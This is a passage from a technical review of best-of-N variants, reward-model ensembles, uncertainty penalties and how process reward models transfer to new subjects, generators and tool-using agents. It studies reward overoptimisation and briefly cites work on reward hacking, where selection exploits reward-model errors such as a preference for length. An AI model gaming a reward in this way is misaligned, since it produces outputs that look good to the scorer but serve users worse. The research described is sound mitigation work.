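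With T fixed, soft best-of-N approaches a fixed distribution as N grows, so more samples don't make the selection ever stricter. In that distribution, each output's probability is proportional to its probability under the generator times e^(score/T). In the proofs in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) use the bound that the KL divergence of this distribution from soft best-of-N is at most log(1 + c/N), where c doesn't depend on N. They conclude from theory and experiments that soft selection reduces overoptimisation, and that it helps most when the reward model is poor.

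HedgeTune can also choose T. Khalaf and colleagues apply the exponential to percentiles instead of raw scores, so one enormous score can't dominate the selection. At the best T, true quality and score percentile have zero covariance among the outputs the rule selects. If higher-scoring outputs are still better among these, T should be lower, and if they are worse, T should be higher.

They first tested this on 60,000 responses to a single prompt, with true scores they constructed. The true score matched the reward model's score except for the highest-scoring responses, where it fell as the reward model's score rose. When this mismatch affected the top 5% of responses, soft selection with the best T achieved true scores about 10% higher than best-of-N from roughly 50 samples onwards.

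A more realistic experiment followed the design of Gao and colleagues, in which a larger reward model stands in for human raters. The generator had 1.4 billion parameters and the reward models had 44 million. Some of the reward models were trained on data with a quarter of the labels flipped. Where true quality rose and then fell with N, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen T reached the peak without the later decline. Where a reward model's scores were inversely related to true quality throughout, the best setting ignored the scores and returned a random draw, because soft best-of-N can't favour lower scores, but choosing that setting required knowing the true scores.

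Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger reward model or a language model judge can supply the true scores for this one-time calibration. HedgeTune then can't detect errors that the stronger model or judge shares with the weaker reward model. Apart from calibration, soft best-of-N takes the same compute as best-of-N.

Best-of-Poisson runs best-of-N with a random number of samples, one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. For a given average score percentile, its KL divergence from the generator is within 0.007 of the lowest possible. Only μ needs tuning, but the method doesn't correct the scores, and in the experiments true quality still fell when μ was too large.

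### InferenceTimePessimism step by step

Best-of-N can make an output up to N times as likely as it was under the generator, which is why its worst-case regret grows with N. InferenceTimePessimism, the algorithm by Huang and colleagues that reaches the lowest regret any method can guarantee, separates this factor from the number of samples. It aims for a distribution in which each output's probability is its probability under the generator times the weight

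max(0, (score − λ) / β).

The user chooses β, and a larger value keeps the result closer to the generator. The algorithm calculates the cutoff λ as follows:

1. It draws N outputs and scores them.
2. It finds the λ at which the average weight of these outputs is 1, so that the probabilities add up to one.
3. It goes through outputs one at a time and accepts each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight. The first one accepted is the result.
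4. If it accepts none of N outputs, it returns one more draw from the generator. (In the experiments, Huang and colleagues returned the best-of-N choice instead.)

Suppose the four outputs above are equally likely under the generator. At β = 0.2 the cutoff is 0.4, and at β = 0.5 it is 0.05.

| Score | Weight, β = 0.2 | Probability, β = 0.2 | Weight, β = 0.5 | Probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
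| 0.2 | 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 7.5% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0% | 0.7 | 17.5% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 25% | 1.1 | 27.5% |
| 1.0 | 3 | 75% | 1.9 | 47.5% |

If 1.0 is the highest possible score, the largest weight at β = 0.2 is 3. The third step then always accepts an output that scores 1.0 and accepts an output that scores 0.6 with probability 1/3. It needs three draws on average, compared with 1.9 at β = 0.5.

The weight InferenceTimePessimism gives an output grows linearly with its score, while the weight in soft best-of-N grows exponentially, so soft best-of-N can return rare, badly overrated outputs much more often. Suppose the four scores remain equally common, except that one output in 1,000 gets a score of 3 by mistake. With plenty of samples, InferenceTimePessimism at β = 0.5 returns the overrated output 0.6% of the time, and soft best-of-N at T = 0.5 returns it 10% of the time. Best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of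 the time.

The optimal β is of order ε/√C, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error and C measures how well the generator covers the better policy's outputs. With the earlier values, ε = 0.01 and C = 10, β is about 0.003, and the number of samples needed is of order 1/β, or about 300, ignoring constants and logarithms. Users rarely know ε or C, so they have to tune β on labelled prompts, just as they would tune N. But with a good β, increasing N can't push performance below the guaranteed level, although performance that starts above that level can still decline.

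Huang and colleagues compared their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, with best-of-N on GSM8K, using at most 8,192 samples for InferenceTimePessimism and exactly 8,192 for best-of-N. Each cell gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single draw, first for InferenceTimePessimism with the best β and then for best-of-N. The reward models get larger from left to right.

| Generator | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
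|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| Phi-3-Small | 0.3 / −3.1 | 1.3 / 1.2 | 5.4 / 5.7 | 4.8 / 5.9 |
| Llama-3-3B | 5.2 / −4.4 | 14.4 / 11.5 | 27.5 / 27.4 | 29.7 / 30.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.2 / −12.1 | 25.4 / 22.5 | 57.3 / 58.3 | 53.2 / 63.7 |

With OASST, the weakest reward model, best-of-N did worse than a single draw for every generator, while InferenceTimePessimism did slightly better than a single draw. With the two strongest reward models, best-of-N did about as well as InferenceTimePessimism or better. Its largest lead was with Mistral-7B and ArmoRM, even though the comparison favoured InferenceTimePessimism by tuning β but not N. When Huang and colleagues also tuned N, the two methods performed similarly. Sriraman and Block write that, in the same results, tuned best-of-N mostly either achieved higher accuracy or needed fewer samples.

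Huang and colleagues expected a small difference here, because best-of-N is already close to optimal when answers are simply right or wrong. A preliminary test on open-ended prompts, with 128 questions and only five repetitions, was too noisy to tell the methods apart. On one GSM8K problem they examined, ArmoRM gave its top scores only to correct solutions, so longer searches could only help, and a method that limits its reliance on high scores would lose accuracy without any benefit.

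InferenceTimePessimism has no information about an output beyond its score. If the output that scores 1.0 in the example is wrong, the algorithm still returns it 75% of the time at β = 0.2. It limits the damage from overrated outputs when they are rare, but not when the generator produces them often.

### Picking at random from the top

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule with much the same purpose. It draws N outputs, keeps the N/M highest-scoring ones and returns one of those at random. With N = 1,000 and M = 10, it picks from the top 100. No output becomes more than about M times as likely as it was under the generator, however large N is.

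If a reward model ranks a proportion e of random pairs in the wrong order, the bound on its error among the selected outputs grows to N·e for best-of-N but stays at M·e for the simpler rule. When e is 0.1%, the bound is 100% for best-of-1,000, which guarantees nothing, and 1% for the simpler rule with M = 10.

The rule also helps in the earlier case, where 30% of outputs are correct, 2% have a flaw that makes the reward model score them above all others, and the reward model ranks everything else perfectly. Best-of-100 is right only 13% of the time. With a large N, picking from the top tenth is right about 80% of the time, because a fifth of that group is flawed and the rest is correct. Picking from the top quarter raises this to 92%. Picking from the top 2% lowers it to zero, so the rule works only if M is small enough for the reward model's errors.

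Once N is many times larger than M, more samples only locate the top tenth more precisely. The rule prevents harm from extra search mostly by making little use of it. Its win rate against a fresh draw, judged by the reward model's own scores, can't exceed 1 − 1/(2M), or 95% for M = 10, while the win rate of best-of-N would keep rising towards 100%.

The rule takes no more compute than best-of-N and doesn't require estimating a cutoff. Sriraman and Block prove that it can achieve a far better win rate than InferenceTimePessimism, even when both have their best settings, but they report no experiments. Since M still needs tuning, they expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice except where performance mustn't decline as N grows.

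### Asking several reward models

The selection rules so far treat two outputs with the same score alike. Another approach is to estimate how uncertain each score is and lower the uncertain ones. Researchers first tried this with ensembles, in which several reward models score every output. The search can then use each output's average score or, more cautiously, its lowest.

Ensembles of reward models help reduce overoptimization, as Coste, Anwar and colleagues reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). *Helping or Herding?*, by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), reports that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

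Averaging removes only the errors that the members don't share. If each of k reward models has an error variance of v, and any two have errors with correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

v · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

With ρ = 0.6, five models reduce the variance to 68% of v, and no number of models can reduce it below 60%. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share errors, such as overrating length. When they do, even the lowest of their scores is too high, and their agreement is a poor sign of accuracy. An ensemble needs no labels beyond its members' training data, but it multiplies the compute needed for scoring by k.

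### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) estimate uncertainty with one reward model and one small extra network. They object that InferenceTimePessimism discourages all unusual outputs equally, including good ones. Their method, caution, applies a separate penalty to each output.

A reward model converts text into long lists of numbers, its internal features, before it calculates a score. Yu, Wu and Block train the extra network to predict these features on typical outputs, which they get by sampling from the generator on training prompts. This requires no quality labels. The network should predict well on outputs like those and badly on unfamiliar ones, so the penalty is the squared distance between the predicted and actual features. The search then selects the output with the highest value of

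score − w · penalty.

The weight w sets the strength of the penalty, and both terms are first rescaled to the same mean and spread. The idea reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards a system for reaching situations where its predictions fail.

The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator and OASST as the reward model, with the number of samples, N, going up to 512. The extra network was trained only on GSM8K problems, so the other two datasets test whether the penalty transfers. BigBench-Hard consists of difficult reasoning tasks, many outside mathematics. Each cell gives the accuracy at the best N, then at N = 512.

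| Dataset | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% / 71.5% | 81.3% / 80.3% | 82.6% / 81.1% |
| MATH500 | 11.5% / 8.5% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 12.3% / 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% / 1.7% | 22.9% / 22.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy by 9.6 percentage points at 512 samples and by 3.3 points at the best N. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is relative and compares the new method's peak with the reward model's accuracy at 512 samples. With the penalty, accuracy still fell by 1.5 points after its peak, so the penalty greatly reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it.

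On the other two datasets, ignoring the reward model's score and picking the most familiar output worked best. The penalty is useful there mainly because the reward model is so bad. With a better reward model, there might be much less for the penalty to correct. Yu, Wu and Block concentrated on OASST.

The accuracies on MATH500 are low, possibly because the scoring rejected many answers for their format. In experiments by Park and colleagues, the smaller Llama-3.2-1B scored 23% when the search nearly always stopped after one draw, about twice what the larger model achieved here. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model gave a higher score to a long, wrong solution without the required final line, while the penalty favoured a short, correct one that had it. Part of the gain may therefore come from selecting answers in the expected format rather than answers with sound reasoning.

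Which features the extra network predicted mattered more than the exact weight of the penalty. On GSM8K, accuracy at 512 samples stayed between 80% and 81% when the penalty made up 60% to 100% of the combined score. When the network predicted random features instead of the reward model's own, accuracy never exceeded 75%. A larger network predicted the features more accurately but led to worse answers being selected, probably because it also predicted the features well on unfamiliar outputs.

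Scoring an output with caution takes two additional passes through networks, which require compute of the same order as the original score. The developer also needs prompts that resemble those the system will receive, and some labelled ones to choose w. The penalty can't detect an error that looks familiar. For example, a neat solution to the Beth's cookies problem that treats a dozen as ten and gives the answer 5 in the required format would probably get a small penalty. A correct solution that uses an unusual method could get a large one.

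## How reward models fail on new subjects and new generators

A penalty for unfamiliar outputs can keep a search away from outputs that a reward model is likely to misjudge, but it doesn't make the scores more accurate. Many developers need accurate scores on unfamiliar outputs because they don't have training data for every subject and generator they use.

### Three changes that make outputs unfamiliar

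A reward model learns from pairs of a question x and an output y. The probability of a pair in the training data is P(x) · π(y | x), where P(x) is how often the question comes up and π(y | x) is how often the generator answers it with y.

A new subject changes P, the distribution of questions. For example, a reward model trained on word problems like the one about Beth's cookies might have to score answers about contract law. A new generator changes π, the distribution of answers to each question, so even if the questions stay the same, the answers can be longer, follow another format or contain different mistakes. Search changes neither, but kinds of output that were rare in training can become common among those it returns.

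Step-by-step search can change the outputs quickly. Suppose half of a generator's steps are short, and a reward model scores short steps higher. Picking the best of four finished ten-step solutions gives an average of 6.6 short steps, compared with 5 without selection. Picking the best of four versions of every step raises the average to 9.4. Without search, only about 1% of the generator's solutions have at least nine short steps, so the training data would contain few examples like these.

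### What a reward model can learn instead of correctness

Training favours any feature that predicts the labels. Suppose 80% of the training solutions that end by checking the arithmetic are right, compared with 40% of the others. A reward model can then reduce its loss by giving higher scores to solutions that end with a check. If a new generator ends every solution with a check, this feature no longer separates right solutions from wrong ones.

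Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, found what looks like a learned preference for length. They compared two RLHFlow process reward models, both built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One was trained on solutions from a version of Mistral 7B, averaging 237 tokens, and the other on solutions from DeepSeekMath 7B, averaging 333. With the same generator and budget, search used nearly twice as many tokens when guided by the DeepSeek-trained reward model as when guided by the Mistral-trained one.

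One test problem asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that contains only the digits 0 and 2. Beam search with the Mistral-trained reward model generated 890 tokens and returned 660, which contains a 6. With the DeepSeek-trained model, it generated 2,419 tokens, tried several numbers and reached the correct answer, 2,220. Each reward model gave the final answer from its own search a score of 0.81.

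Liu and colleagues suggest that the length of the training solutions caused the difference, but they did not test this. The outputs differed in length by a factor of nearly 2 and the training solutions by a factor of 1.4, as one would expect if search amplified a learned preference. But the two sets of training solutions came from different generators, so they may also differ in quality. A direct test would train two reward models on solutions that differ only in length.

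Some errors have causes other than distribution shift. Liu and colleagues found similar mistakes on MATH, which had supplied training problems. In one example, a solution confused two sides of a right triangle and answered 10 instead of √51, but its last step scored 0.99. In another, a solution that correctly simplified √242 to 11√2 ended with a score of 0.46.

### The same problems with a new generator

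Liu and colleagues tested seven open process reward models with generators from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, mostly with budgets of 4 to 256 candidates. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote solutions for MATH500, search guided by reward models from the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math series kept improving as the budget grew. Search guided by Math-Shepherd or either RLHFlow model did worse than majority voting.

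Reportedly, reward models often misjudge the outputs of generators they were not trained on, and step-by-step search then gets stuck with poor partial solutions. Consistent with this, best-of-N usually beat step-by-step search with Math-Shepherd and the RLHFlow models, while step-by-step search did better with the Skywork and Qwen models.

An unfamiliar generator can't fully explain these failures, because none of the seven reward models was trained on solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Skywork was trained on solutions from a version of Llama 2 and from Qwen2-Math models, and the Qwen reward models were trained on solutions from Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math. The reward models that worked well were all built on Qwen2.5-Math, which Liu and colleagues mention as a possible reason these models transferred better. The Qwen reward models also had cleaner labels, because their developers used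 a language model to remove wrong steps that were marked as correct.

Among Qwen2.5 generators with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, step-by-step search did better than best-of-N for the small ones and worse for the large ones. Liu and colleagues think strong generators don't need help with individual steps. The large generators' solutions may also have been less like the reward models' training data, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

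A weighted vote can hide a reward model's errors. If every solution gets the same score, the weighted vote is the same as a majority vote, and a somewhat misleading reward model rarely overturns a clear majority. Best-of-N lacks this protection because it returns the single highest-scoring solution. On MATH500 with the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model, accuracy was 86.8% for majority voting, 86.6% to 87.0% for weighted votes, and only 83.0% to 85.8% for best-of-N, depending on how the step scores were combined. A weighted vote that merely matches majority voting is therefore weak evidence that a reward model works.

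### Maths reward models on other subjects

In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested maths-trained process reward models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. They used up to 150 questions per subject, with solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then trained their own reward model, VersaPRM, on all 14 subjects.

The table shows the accuracy of majority voting over 16 solutions, and how many percentage points were added by weighting each solution's vote by its lowest step score. The maths reward model is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on PRM800K, a set of maths solutions with human labels for each step.

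| Subject | Majority vote | Gain with maths reward model | Gain with VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +4.8 | +6.5 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +2.9 | +6.3 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +2.0 | +7.5 |
| Computer science | 55.8% | +0.3 | +2.8 |
| Biology | 75.4% | +0.3 | +4.6 |
| Law | 35.9% | +0.4 | +7.9 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | +0.3 | +4.3 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.2 | +1.5 |

The maths reward model's gain in law amounts to about half a question out of 145. Four other maths-trained reward models did little better. Across the nine categories furthest from mathematics, all five improved on majority voting by less than one point on average. With best-of-N, the open maths reward models beat majority voting in only one group of subjects, mathematics.

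VersaPRM's gain in law amounts to 11 or 12 more correct answers, and its gain in history to about two. With so few questions per subject, small differences between subjects mean little.

### Making training data for many subjects

Zeng and colleagues made VersaPRM's training data as follows:

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 step-by-step solutions to each of 5,750 MMLU-Pro questions, none of which were in the test set.
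2. A filter removed solutions that were too long or had no readable answer, which left 84,098.
3. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct looked for the first bad step in each solution. Its prompt included the correct answer and definitions of good, acceptable and bad steps.
4. All steps before the first bad one counted as correct and the bad step as wrong. The dataset left out any later steps.

This takes much less compute than sampling many completions from every step. To check the labels, Zeng and colleagues read 90 of the solutions. They agreed with 83% of the labels on solutions marked fully correct and 70% on those marked as containing an error. From this they estimate that about a quarter of all solutions have a wrong label, which they consider comparable to PRM800K's error rate.

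When the labelling prompt left out the definitions and the correct answer, agreement on the solutions marked correct fell from 83% to 7%. The experiment removed both at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. If the labeller needs the correct answer, the method works only for questions with a known answer.

Zeng and colleagues built VersaPRM from a Llama reward model they had already trained on PRM800K. To test whether VersaPRM had merely learned the format of MMLU-Pro questions, they trained one version on only the maths part of the new data and another on a random mix of subjects of the same size. The mixed version did better in maths and in other subjects, so the variety of subjects helped. However, every subject in the test set also appeared in VersaPRM's training data, so the experiment shows that one reward model can learn many subjects, but not that it can judge a subject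 missing from its training.

VersaPRM's performance also depended on the model it was trained from. A version built on Qwen2.5-Math did worse than the original, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to Qwen2.5-Math's limited general knowledge. A version built on Llama without the earlier maths training performed similarly to the original outside mathematics but worse within it.

VersaPRM also worked with some new generators. Its results followed a similar pattern when the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote the solutions. On law questions answered by DeepSeek-R1, VersaPRM did slightly better than majority voting, though this test used only 16 solutions per question.

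### Judging whether each step follows

No training set can cover the facts of every subject, but contradictions and irrelevant steps look much the same in law and in chemistry. *ContextPRM* (2025) therefore trains a reward model to judge whether each step follows from the one before it. The model reads only the question, the previous step and the current one, whereas an ordinary process reward model reads the question and all the steps so far.

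ContextPRM's training labels count every step after a bad one as wrong, even if it follows from the step before. The language model GPT-4o mini produced these labels by relabelling VersaPRM's training solutions, marking a step as bad if it was false, misread the question, contained a logical fallacy or was irrelevant. In the attempt at Beth's problem that took a dozen to be ten, the last step divides 80 cookies by 16 to get 5. A pure test of coherence would accept this step because it follows from the previous one, but ContextPRM's labelling rule would count it as wrong because of the earlier mistake.

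ContextPRM learns about facts as well as logic. In one of the paper's examples, a step in a solution states that the body needs biotin to break down fatty acids, but the answer key lists riboflavin. ContextPRM scored this step 0.01, while VersaPRM scored it 0.98. The argument's structure is sound, so recognising the mistake takes knowledge of biochemistry.

The new labels were much stricter. GPT-4o mini marked an error in 25% of the solutions that had been labelled fully correct, and it placed the first error earlier in 57% of the others. Zeng and colleagues treat these changes as improvements. When they checked the labels on 30 fully correct solutions by hand, they disagreed with about 17% of them, so some of the newly marked errors may not be real, but the sample is too small to settle this.

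On the test set used for VersaPRM, weighted voting with ContextPRM beat majority voting by an average of 6.5 percentage points in the nine categories furthest from mathematics. The ContextPRM paper gives VersaPRM's gain as 2.2 points in one place and 2.7 in another, while Zeng and colleagues report 3.3 with 16 solutions. ContextPRM leads by any of these figures, but the size of its lead is uncertain. In mathematics, ContextPRM was 2.2 points less accurate than VersaPRM.

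Outside mathematics, using only the new labels or only the shorter input improved on VersaPRM by about one point, while using both improved on it by 4.3 points. The paper explains that the labels and input have to match, because a reward model can't learn coherence well from labels made for a different purpose.

The single-subject experiments are a better test of transfer. Each version of ContextPRM was trained on questions from one subject and tested on all of them. The average gain over majority voting was 3.6 points after training on psychology, 3.4 on philosophy, 2.9 on health, 1.7 on physics and 1.2 on history. Several of these reward models did better outside mathematics than VersaPRM, which was trained on every subject.

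The paper concludes that a reward model learns more from subjects that involve a lot of logic than from those that involve a lot of facts. This is plausible for philosophy and history, but less obviously so for health and physics. The amount of data may also have affected the results, since subjects averaged about 410 training questions, so some must have had fewer than the maximum of 500. All the experiments used multiple-choice questions from one benchmark and solutions from one generator, so they test transfer to new subjects but not to new kinds of task.

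### Why transfer from mathematics to code can succeed

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained two process reward models from Qwen2.5-72B, one on maths solutions and one on programming solutions, and used them to select programs. The table gives average accuracy over four coding benchmarks. The two Coder models generated eight programs per problem, and QwQ generated four.

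| Generator | Majority vote | Maths-trained reward model | Code-trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 55.4% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 62.8% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 64.4% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

The maths-trained reward model did better than the code-trained one in eight of the 12 combinations of generator and benchmark, did worse in two, and tied in two. This could mean that maths training transfers well or that the code training was poor. The maths data included human labels from PRM800K, while a language model had labelled all the code data.

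These results are compatible with those of Zeng and colleagues. Code is closer to mathematics than law is, because code and mathematics both depend on exact steps, where one slip can spoil the result. Closeness doesn't explain everything, since Zeng and colleagues' maths reward model gained only 0.3 points in computer science. However, those were multiple-choice questions, and many such questions test knowledge of the field rather than the ability to write a program.

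The base models also differed greatly. Training on maths solutions can teach a model to look for errors, but the model must also know a subject well enough to recognise them. Qwen2.5-72B is a general model about ten times as large as the specialised maths model behind Zeng and colleagues' Qwen reward model, and it probably knew a lot about programming before it was trained on maths solutions. Neither study varied the base model's size and the distance between subjects separately, so this explanation is untested.

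Chen and colleagues also looked for signs that their reward model relies on general patterns of reasoning. They compared how strongly different solutions activate the weights of a language model. By this measure, maths solutions and programs selected by the maths- and code-trained reward models were more alike (a similarity of 31.0) than unselected ones (26.8). In one example, solutions that reconsidered an earlier step got higher scores. A preference for such solutions would transfer wherever they are more likely to be correct, but could mislead the search elsewhere.

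### Legal exams

Romano, Schwarz and Giofrè (2025), in *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks*, tested seven reward models on five sets of legal multiple-choice questions. The researchers work for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information. They trained two of the seven themselves, using general and legal data. Both were outcome reward models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. The other five were two general outcome reward models from the Skywork series, VersaPRM, and two Qwen process reward models trained on mathematics.

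They used the reward models for best-of-N and for a form of beam search that splits its budget among independent searches to keep the solutions varied. With a large general reward model or VersaPRM, these methods beat majority voting on average only for the weakest generator, Llama-3.2-3B, by about 1.4%. Some other combinations did better. The table shows improvements over majority voting with 16 samples, as a percentage of majority voting's accuracy.

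| Method and reward model | 3B generator | 8B generator | 70B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, VersaPRM 8B | +2.9% | +0.2% | +1.6% |
| Best-of-N, legal 70B | +4.5% | +2.2% | +1.2% |
| Step-by-step search, Qwen maths 72B | +4.0% | +2.0% | −0.1% |

The 70B generator's 1.2% gain in the second row comes entirely from LEXam-32, whose questions each have 32 possible answers. The legal reward model beat majority voting by 10.2% on that benchmark but did about 1% worse on average on the other four. Step-by-step search with the maths reward model gained 12.4% over majority voting on LEXam-32 and lost about 3% on average on the other four. On LEXam, the four-option version, both methods did slightly worse than majority voting.

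Romano and colleagues explain that majority voting works poorly with so many options because the answers become much noisier. With 16 samples and 32 options, the most common answer may have only three or four votes, so a reward model can easily change the result. However, accuracy on LEXam-32 was around 20%, so the 12.4% relative improvement is only about two percentage points.

VersaPRM's results show that a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to others in the same subject. In Zeng and colleagues' test, a weighted vote with VersaPRM added 7.9 percentage points in law. On the new legal benchmarks, with the same 8-billion-parameter generator, best-of-N with VersaPRM improved on majority voting by just 0.2%. Zeng and colleagues used a different selection method, but they also found that best-of-N beat majority voting in every group of subjects. A likely reason for the smaller gain on the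 new benchmarks is that Zeng and colleagues' training and test questions came from the same benchmark.

Legal training made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter reward models. The 70-billion-parameter legal model often beat the general ones, and Romano and colleagues conclude that specialisation helps most at large scale. But the largest general reward model they tested had 27 billion parameters, so the larger model's advantage could come from its size rather than its legal training.

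Results from the two maths-trained Qwen models give some support to the idea that larger base models transfer better. VersaPRM consistently beat the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model when both guided step-by-step search. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which also had no legal training, improved the smaller generators more than any other process reward model did.

### Agents that use tools

An agent that uses tools searches files, calls other programs and reads what they return, as well as writing an answer. A reward model for such an agent has to score each action, typically a structured command, given everything that has happened so far. The subject, the format and the generator's typical errors all differ from those in maths solutions.

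*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains 984 test cases drawn from four existing benchmarks for tool-using agents. Each case includes the history of a task, a correct next action and a plausible wrong one, so guessing would be right half the time. Some wrong actions were produced by having a model choose the action at one step of an otherwise correct run. Others are the first mistakes in complete runs that failed, where a language model identified the mistake and wrote the correct action. Three language models checked the cases, and their verdicts agreed with human judgment on 96 of 100 sampled cases.

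An error can depend on a detail of a single command. In one case, a user asks the agent to copy some files into a backup folder. The wrong action gives the files' full paths, which matches what the user wants, but the copy command works only on files in the current folder, so the agent first has to move to the right folder.

Three process reward models trained on maths chose the correct action 51% to 53% of the time on average, and one trained on web browsing chose it 49% of the time. GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no special training for the task, scored 73% to 75%.

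A reward model that averages close to 50% can still do better than chance on some tasks and worse than chance on others. A Qwen maths reward model chose correctly in 69% of cases from the ToolTalk benchmark but only 30% of cases from GTA, where reversing its preferences would have made it much more accurate. Li and colleagues used several models as reward models for best-of-8 on GTA and a third benchmark, BFCL. Models with higher scores on ToolPRMBench brought larger gains, and those below 50% often made the agent's results worse.

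Li and colleagues also trained three reward models from Qwen3-4B. ToolPRM-Base learned to choose between the two actions directly. ToolPRM-CoT learned to write out its reasoning first, and ToolPRM-GRPO also went through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct choices. The training data came only from BFCL and ToolSandbox, with separate cases held back for testing. The table shows each model's average accuracy over two benchmarks.

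| Reward model | BFCL and ToolSandbox | GTA and ToolTalk, not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 34% | 65% |
| ToolPRM-Base | 63% | 52% |
| ToolPRM-CoT | 70% | 56% |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 78% | 79% |

Training on correct choices alone, or on reasoning copied from a larger model, improved accuracy on the familiar benchmarks but reduced it on the new ones. Only reinforcement learning improved accuracy on both sets. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one small base model and two new benchmarks.

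The BFCL results need particular caution. GPT-5 chose the correct action in only 44% of the BFCL cases, although it was one of the three models that had checked the labels. The correct choice may depend on conventions that are hard to infer without training, or some labels may be disputable. ToolPRM-GRPO scored 86% on BFCL, possibly in part because it learned such conventions from the training cases.

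Collecting real mistakes for every new tool takes a lot of work, so Li and colleagues also tried inserting artificial ones into correct runs. Training on these improved accuracy on GTA by more than 22% in relative terms, but it barely helped on ToolTalk and slightly hurt one of the two reward models there. Zeng and colleagues had used a language model to introduce 73,829 errors into correct steps for VersaPRM, and found no significant improvement. Artificial errors may be too unlike the mistakes that generators make.

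## Judges that reason before they score

ToolPRM-CoT writes out its reasoning, but its performance dropped on unfamiliar tool-use benchmarks, so reasoning alone isn't enough to make a judge transfer well. A generative judge might still transfer better than a scalar reward model, which outputs only a number.

A scalar reward model has its criteria built into its weights, including accidental ones such as a preference for length. A generative judge can write new criteria for each question. It might write that a good condolence letter names the person who died and avoids advice, or that a good answer to a contract law question finds the right rule and applies it to the facts. It gets these criteria from its language model's general training, which covers far more subjects than any set of labelled comparisons.

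Writing out its reasoning also gives the judge more computation. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bringing Value Models Back* that when a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, outputs a score directly, it goes through a fixed number of layers. Complexity theorists widely believe that some problems need more sequential steps as the input gets longer, and predicting whether a partial solution will succeed can be one of them. A larger network of the same depth doesn't remove this limit, but each token of written reasoning adds more steps. In theory, the reasoning can grow with the problem, but real judges have to stop after a limited number of tokens.

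A convincing test of transfer would train both kinds of reward model from the same language model on the same data, then have them score outputs less and less like that data. If reasoning improves transfer, the judge's advantage should grow as the outputs become less familiar. The test should also run a search with each model and measure the share of the oracle gain captured, as well as pairwise accuracy.

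### DeepSeek-GRM

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built a generative judge called DeepSeek-GRM from Google's open model Gemma-2-27B. Given several letters of condolence, it would work as follows:

1. It reads the request and all the letters, in random order.
2. It writes principles for judging them, such as the two above.
3. It writes a critique of the letters based on those principles.
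4. It gives each letter a whole-number score from 1 to 10.
5. It repeats these steps up to 32 times and adds up each letter's scores.

The principles and scores vary from one repetition to the next. If two letters score 7 and 7 in the first repetition, 8 and 6 in the second, and 6 and 7 in the third, their totals are 21 and 20, so voting can separate letters that sometimes tie. A scalar reward model gives the same number every time, so repeating it adds no information.

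Some critiques are poor, so Liu and colleagues trained a separate scalar reward model to filter them. It estimates how likely each critique is to have led to the right choice, and by default only the half it rates highest count in the vote.

DeepSeek-GRM first learned to imitate critiques that had led to correct choices. The researchers dropped comparisons as too easy if all three sampled critiques were right. Reinforcement learning then gave the judge +1 if it scored the best response above all the others and −1 otherwise. This reward depends only on the scores, so nothing directly checks whether a critique is sound.

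The quality of a judge's principles matters more than whether it has any. In a preliminary test on difficult chat questions, Gemma-2-27B chose correctly 59% of the time without principles, 64% with its own, and 68% with principles from GPT-4o that the researchers kept only if they had led to the right choice. A judge in normal use couldn't filter principles this way, because doing so requires the correct answers. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own unfiltered principles.

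The table compares DeepSeek-GRM with a scalar Bradley–Terry model that Liu and colleagues trained from the same base model on the same comparisons. PPE Preference contains choices that users made, and PPE Correctness contains pairs in which one answer is verifiably better. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness. The numbers are percentages of correct choices.

| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
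|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar baseline | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
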